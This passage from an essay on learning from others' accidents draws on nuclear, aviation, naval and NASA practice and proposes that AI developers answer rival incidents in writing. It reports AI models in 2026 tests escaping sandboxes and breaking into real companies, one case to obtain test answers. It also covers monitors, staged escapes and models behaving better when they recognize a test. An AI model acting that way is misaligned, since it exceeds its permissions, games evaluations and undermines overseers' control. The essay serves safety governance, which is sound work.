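When a case was uncertain, INPO's reviewers also considered whether the event was "generic", meaning it could occur even where the design or procedures differed in detail. This meant looking for what the plants had in common, which is the opposite of differencing. The criterion about other conditions also made near misses harder to dismiss. After an event like the clean-room fire, a reviewer would have had to consider what might have happened if the safety systems had failed.

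No single reviewer could dismiss an event. If two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of the important events, and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss only 1 per cent of them. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, because they have similar training and use the same sheet.

INPO estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of events, or about 150 to 200 a year, would reach detailed analysis. If plants needed to act, INPO normally sent them a short report, colour-coded by urgency, on what had happened, why it mattered and what to consider doing. Staff at each plant then decided whether the recommendations applied there. INPO warned that this was "not always obvious" and asked for "a thoughtful and searching review". The network spared plants from reading thousands of reports, but plant staff still made the decision most open to differencing.

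The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the case, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on relevant experience.

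Differencing may have been part of the problem. Inspectors had already found cracks at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. The NRC task force's working notes, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), include the remark that Davis-Besse was "banking on another 5-years" beyond Oconee's experience of cracking. The notes are brief, and this one does not name anyone or give a reason. If the remark is accurate, people at Davis-Besse knew about the cracks elsewhere and relied on a difference in timing. That difference could only delay cracking at Davis-Besse, and only an inspection could show whether it had already begun.

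There was also a simpler failure in the NRC's own checks. Davis-Besse had committed to a program against boric acid corrosion. Ader, Barker and colleagues (2003), in *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report*, note that NRC staff failed to confirm that the plant was still complying with it effectively, and that the inspection procedure for such programs was not in use there. Their interviewees said that the regulator's own work on outside events generally "stops on dissemination". The NRC interpreted its rules as requiring plant owners to correct a problem found at another plant if it clearly applied to theirs, but nobody reliably checked that they had done so.

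The NRC later set criteria for acceptable written responses and began verifying that plants had done what they promised. In a separate program for finding accident precursors, the NRC screens out about 80 per cent of event reports, then checks a sample of at least 10 per cent of the previous year's reports to see whether staff handled them properly. Checking a sample takes little effort and is a way to find wrongly dismissed events. Any organization that keeps its dismissals on file could do the same.

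There is little direct evidence that the screening prevents accidents. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025) found that the NRC uses outside events effectively when it inspects emergency diesel generators, the kind of equipment that flooded at Fukushima. But it also found that the NRC had not formally evaluated its reactor program since 2012, and that staff were using informal instruction sheets because the official guidance was out of date. The auditors assessed how the NRC handled information and did not estimate how many accidents it had prevented. Dahlin and Baum provide better evidence on results, having found that freight railroads learned from each other's accidents through the recommendations and rules of outside agencies. Their finding supports having an outside body demand a response, but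 gives little guidance on what form the response should take.

Anthropic's voluntary statement of July 2026 is the closest equivalent among AI developers. Developers could write something similar after every serious accident, because they hear of far fewer than 5,000 a year, but they would have to keep the number of requests low. The NRC (1999) quotes an industry complaint that plants had to respond to both INPO and the NRC about the same events, and people who answer the same request twice may start to treat it as paperwork.

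### Teaching other people's accidents

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors on US Navy ships, has run a seminar called "The Challenger Accident Re-examined" since 1996. By 2003 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A submarine reactor has no booster rockets or O-rings, so students aren't tempted to stop at the technical cause, and the lessons they can use are mainly about how people make decisions.

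Senior NASA managers went to another organization to study their own agency's accident, attending the 143rd presentation of the seminar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers. NASA had a database of lessons learned, but managers did not have to use it.

The Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credits this partly to good design and partly to relentless training that draws on lessons from inside and outside the program. But the record is weak evidence that the Challenger seminar helps prevent accidents, because the Navy had already gone four decades without one when the seminar began.

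Luck could also explain some of the record. By the estimate that Downer cites, power reactors on land have had a serious meltdown about once in every 3,000 years of operation. At that rate, the chance of having none in 5,500 years would be:

e^(−5,500/3,000) ≈ 0.16

So even a fleet that was no safer than those power plants would have had about a 16 per cent chance of a perfect record. The comparison is rough, because naval reactors are smaller and the Navy may count accidents differently.

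AI developers now have good material for a course like this. For example, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in covers the warnings its staff had seen in May and early July. No developer appears to have publicly described a regular course on a competitor's accident, although some may teach one internally.

The main risk of such a course is hindsight bias, but teachers can reduce it by having students make a decision before they learn the outcome. Business schools do this with an exercise called Carter Racing, which disguises the Challenger launch decision as a choice about whether to race in cold weather with an engine that sometimes fails. Many students choose to race and only then learn that the data came from Challenger. After that, they find it hard to believe that only careless people would have launched the shuttle.

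### Reviewers with a fresh view

In his Senate testimony, Woods named three ways to get a fresh view of a risk. An organization can bring in newcomers, have groups with different knowledge and tools work together, or display its data in a new way. The Challenger inquiry gave an example of a new display. Before the launch, engineers had looked at temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage and seen no clear pattern. When the inquiry added the flights without damage, a pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

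Newcomers help counter differencing because they are not yet used to the local safeguards. An engineer who has worked at a refinery for 20 years may say that the separate switch protects the tank, while someone in their first month is more likely to ask when anyone last tested it. This advantage wears off as newcomers learn what everyone else takes for granted. They also have little authority, so the organization has to make sure someone answers their questions.

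The best figures on independent review come from rocket launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that supports the US Air Force, checks a launch from the first design requirements to the analysis after the flight, and formally confirms that the rocket is ready. Its reviewers face no cost or schedule pressure. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2.9 per cent of launches with this review failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

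The Board credits the review with the lower failure rate. A fivefold difference is large, but some of it may be due to the Air Force using more proven rockets or spending more on each launch. The figures also don't show whether the reviewers applied lessons from other organizations' accidents or just caught ordinary engineering mistakes.

Reviewers can also lose their independence if they depend on a project for money, because they then have a reason to accept its claim to be different. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. But a government review in 1990 found that safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that this had never changed.

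Naval Reactors also encourages disagreement among its staff. Its leaders insist on hearing minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself. A company could apply this rule to outside accidents. If everyone in a meeting agreed that a rival's accident was irrelevant, the most senior person there would have to argue that it could happen at their company. No one can separate this rule's effect on the Navy's safety record from the effects of everything else the Navy does.

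AI developers already use outside evaluators. METR's access to Anthropic's records and staff is probably the closest equivalent to an independent launch review, although it came after the break-ins and Anthropic had to agree to it. An evaluator who works with several developers may see similarities that staff at any one company cannot. Confidentiality agreements can prevent the evaluator from telling one client what happened at another, but Irregular alerted its customers in July 2026.

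Irregular's example also shows the risk of relying too much on outsiders, since it had missed the open connection in its own tests. When an outsider helps to run a test, someone else needs to check it.

### Sharing reports through a neutral body

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

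The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator and has no power to take away anyone's licence. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. This protects the people who report and may also reduce differencing, because readers cannot dismiss an incident by pointing to another airline's poor reputation. But removing too much detail can leave readers unable to tell whether the same thing could happen to them.

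Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the reporting system contributed. The main argument for neutral reporting is that it brings near misses like United's to people who would otherwise not hear of them.

AI developers have less mature systems for reporting incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but covered only tangible harm from systems already in use and left out near misses. The paper proposes that developers report incidents, near misses and dangerous model abilities to governments, to each other and to independent experts. Other developers would then check their current models for the same risks and update their safeguards.

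Other schemes have since begun. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information, and California passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI. The European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act.

| Scheme | What developers report | What they must do about another developer's incident |
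|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, to other members | No published duty to respond |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to a state office, normally within 15 days | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Take account of incidents with similar models when identifying risks |
| Proposal by Kolt and colleagues | Incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities, to governments, other developers and experts | Check their own models and update safeguards |

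None of the schemes in force requires a developer to respond in writing to a particular accident at another company. The European code comes closest, but a developer could take account of an incident in general terms without saying whether the same thing could happen in its own tests. Much of SB 53's definition of a critical incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the law may not cover events like the break-ins of 2026, where a model breaks into a company during a test and hurts nobody.

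Legislators could close this gap with a fairly small change. The office that receives incident reports could pick out the few that matter to the whole industry, as INPO did, and ask each large developer to reply within a month. The Dahlin and Baum study gives some reason to expect this to work better than leaving the decision to the developers.

Kolt and colleagues would share risk information only with developers that contribute their own. This encourages companies to join but withholds warnings from those that refuse, which may need them most. To protect trade secrets, Kolt and colleagues would also share details of how a model was trained only with governments. A rival could then learn enough to search its own records, but perhaps not enough to show that its model would behave differently. A government office could make that comparison if its staff had the expertise.

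### Testing the claimed difference

The most direct way to settle an argument about a difference is to test it. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent inspectors had recertified it. Even a captain who believed his submarine was better built than Thresher could not dive to full depth before then.

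The results since then are better than those of any other measure. The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines also changed greatly over those decades, and SUBSAFE includes design rules and training as well as inspections. Even so, this is good evidence for a program that required people to prove a submarine was safe before using it fully.

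In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published the results. Neither company's models did better at everything, so the results would have contradicted a claim by either company to be safer than the other in every respect. Anthropic's models refused to answer many more factual questions than OpenAI's but gave fewer wrong answers, and Anthropic judged that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own.

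The companies could design tests that reproduce an accident, which was not the purpose of these. For example, to check Google's claim that Gemini stops once it recognizes a real target, testers could build a sealed copy of the exercise, give the model realistic signs that it had reached a real company, and record what it did. They could also test a rival's model the same way.

Gemini stopped in all three of its known intrusions, but a model with only a 37 per cent chance of stopping each time would do the same about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. To show with similar confidence that a model stops at least 99 per cent of the time, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. The runs would have to vary too, because 300 copies of one exercise are weak evidence of how the model would behave in another.

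Even a long series of successes could be misleading if the model recognized the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. The results also apply only to the version tested, and developers replace their models every few months. Tests of simpler safeguards, such as checking whether a machine can reach the internet, are cheaper and easier to trust.

### A reply on one page

A developer could combine several of these measures in a short written reply. For example, a fictional company, Fenwick AI, has a standing safety case for its hacking tests, which includes the claim that a model under test cannot reach the internet. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its accident, Fenwick's staff fill in this form.

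| Question | Fenwick's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | OpenAI's models got out of a closed test and broke into Hugging Face |
| Which claim in our safety case does it put in doubt? | "A model under test cannot reach the internet" |
| What were the causal steps? | 1. Testers switched off protections. 2. The models used an unknown flaw in other software to get online. 3. They attacked a real company to find the test answers. 4. Nobody stopped them in time |
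| What is different here? | A. We do not use the software that had the flaw (step 2). B. A monitor watches every in-house test and can stop it (step 4) |
| What is the evidence? | A. Confirmed, but other software may have unknown flaws. An engineer also tried to reach the internet from each of our four test systems and succeeded on the one our contractor runs. B. The monitor stopped 19 of 20 staged escapes. The contractor's system has no monitor |
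| What did we find in our own records? | We searched 40,000 test runs for outside connections and found two, both on the contractor's system and both harmless downloads. The logs for March are missing |
| What have we decided? | Stop the contractor's tests today. Continue in-house tests only with a person watching. Withdraw the safety-case claim until we have fixed and retested the systems |
| Who reviewed this? | The head of network security, who does not work on tests or releases. One engineer disagreed and wanted to stop all tests until we find the March logs |
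| When will we reopen it? | When OpenAI publishes its full report, when we change the test software or contractor, or on 28 October, whichever comes first |

People at Fenwick could also have written just, "We use different software, and our tests have a monitor." Both claims would have been true of the in-house tests, but the company would not have discovered the contractor's open connection.

The form makes them apply the critical-difference test to each claim. Difference A would have prevented an exact repeat of OpenAI's accident, but it offers no protection against a flaw in other software. The engineer's attempt to get online can reveal a connection that someone left open, but not a flaw that only a skilled model might find. Fenwick's in-house tests therefore depend mainly on the monitor.

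A trial of only 20 escapes leaves a lot of doubt about the monitor's true miss rate, even though it missed just one. A monitor that misses 22 per cent of escapes in the long run would miss one or none in such a trial about 5 per cent of the time. The reviewer therefore insisted that a person also watch the tests until the monitor had passed a larger trial.

The search of past records needs its own check. Staff could plant 50 records of fake outside connections and count how many the search finds. This would test how well the search recognizes a connection, but it would not reveal records that were never included in the search. Anthropic missed its fourth incident because of such a gap, so Fenwick also lists the missing logs.

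The reply has practical consequences because it is linked to Fenwick's safety case. If a claim is withdrawn, managers can no longer use the case to justify the tests that claim covered. Without this link, staff could fill in the form perfectly and carry on as before.

No study has shown that a form like this reduces accidents. Its design relies on judgement, although some parts, such as independent review and proving that a safeguard works before depending on it, have better support. Its most likely failure is the one Ader and colleagues found at the NRC, where staff treated an issue as closed once they had sent a notice. Fenwick could ask a second reviewer to approve every reply that recommends no action, and recheck a sample of old replies each year.

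Lawyers may still object that a written reply creates evidence against the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good records of safety decisions can reduce a developer's liability. They cite research involving judges, lawyers and insurers on how nuclear operators document their governance. The argument is strongest for companies that act on what they find.

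Staying silent has legal risks too. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not have one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that ignored a rival's well-publicized accident might also struggle to defend itself by showing that other developers had ignored it, especially if an engineer could have checked the test machines in an afternoon.
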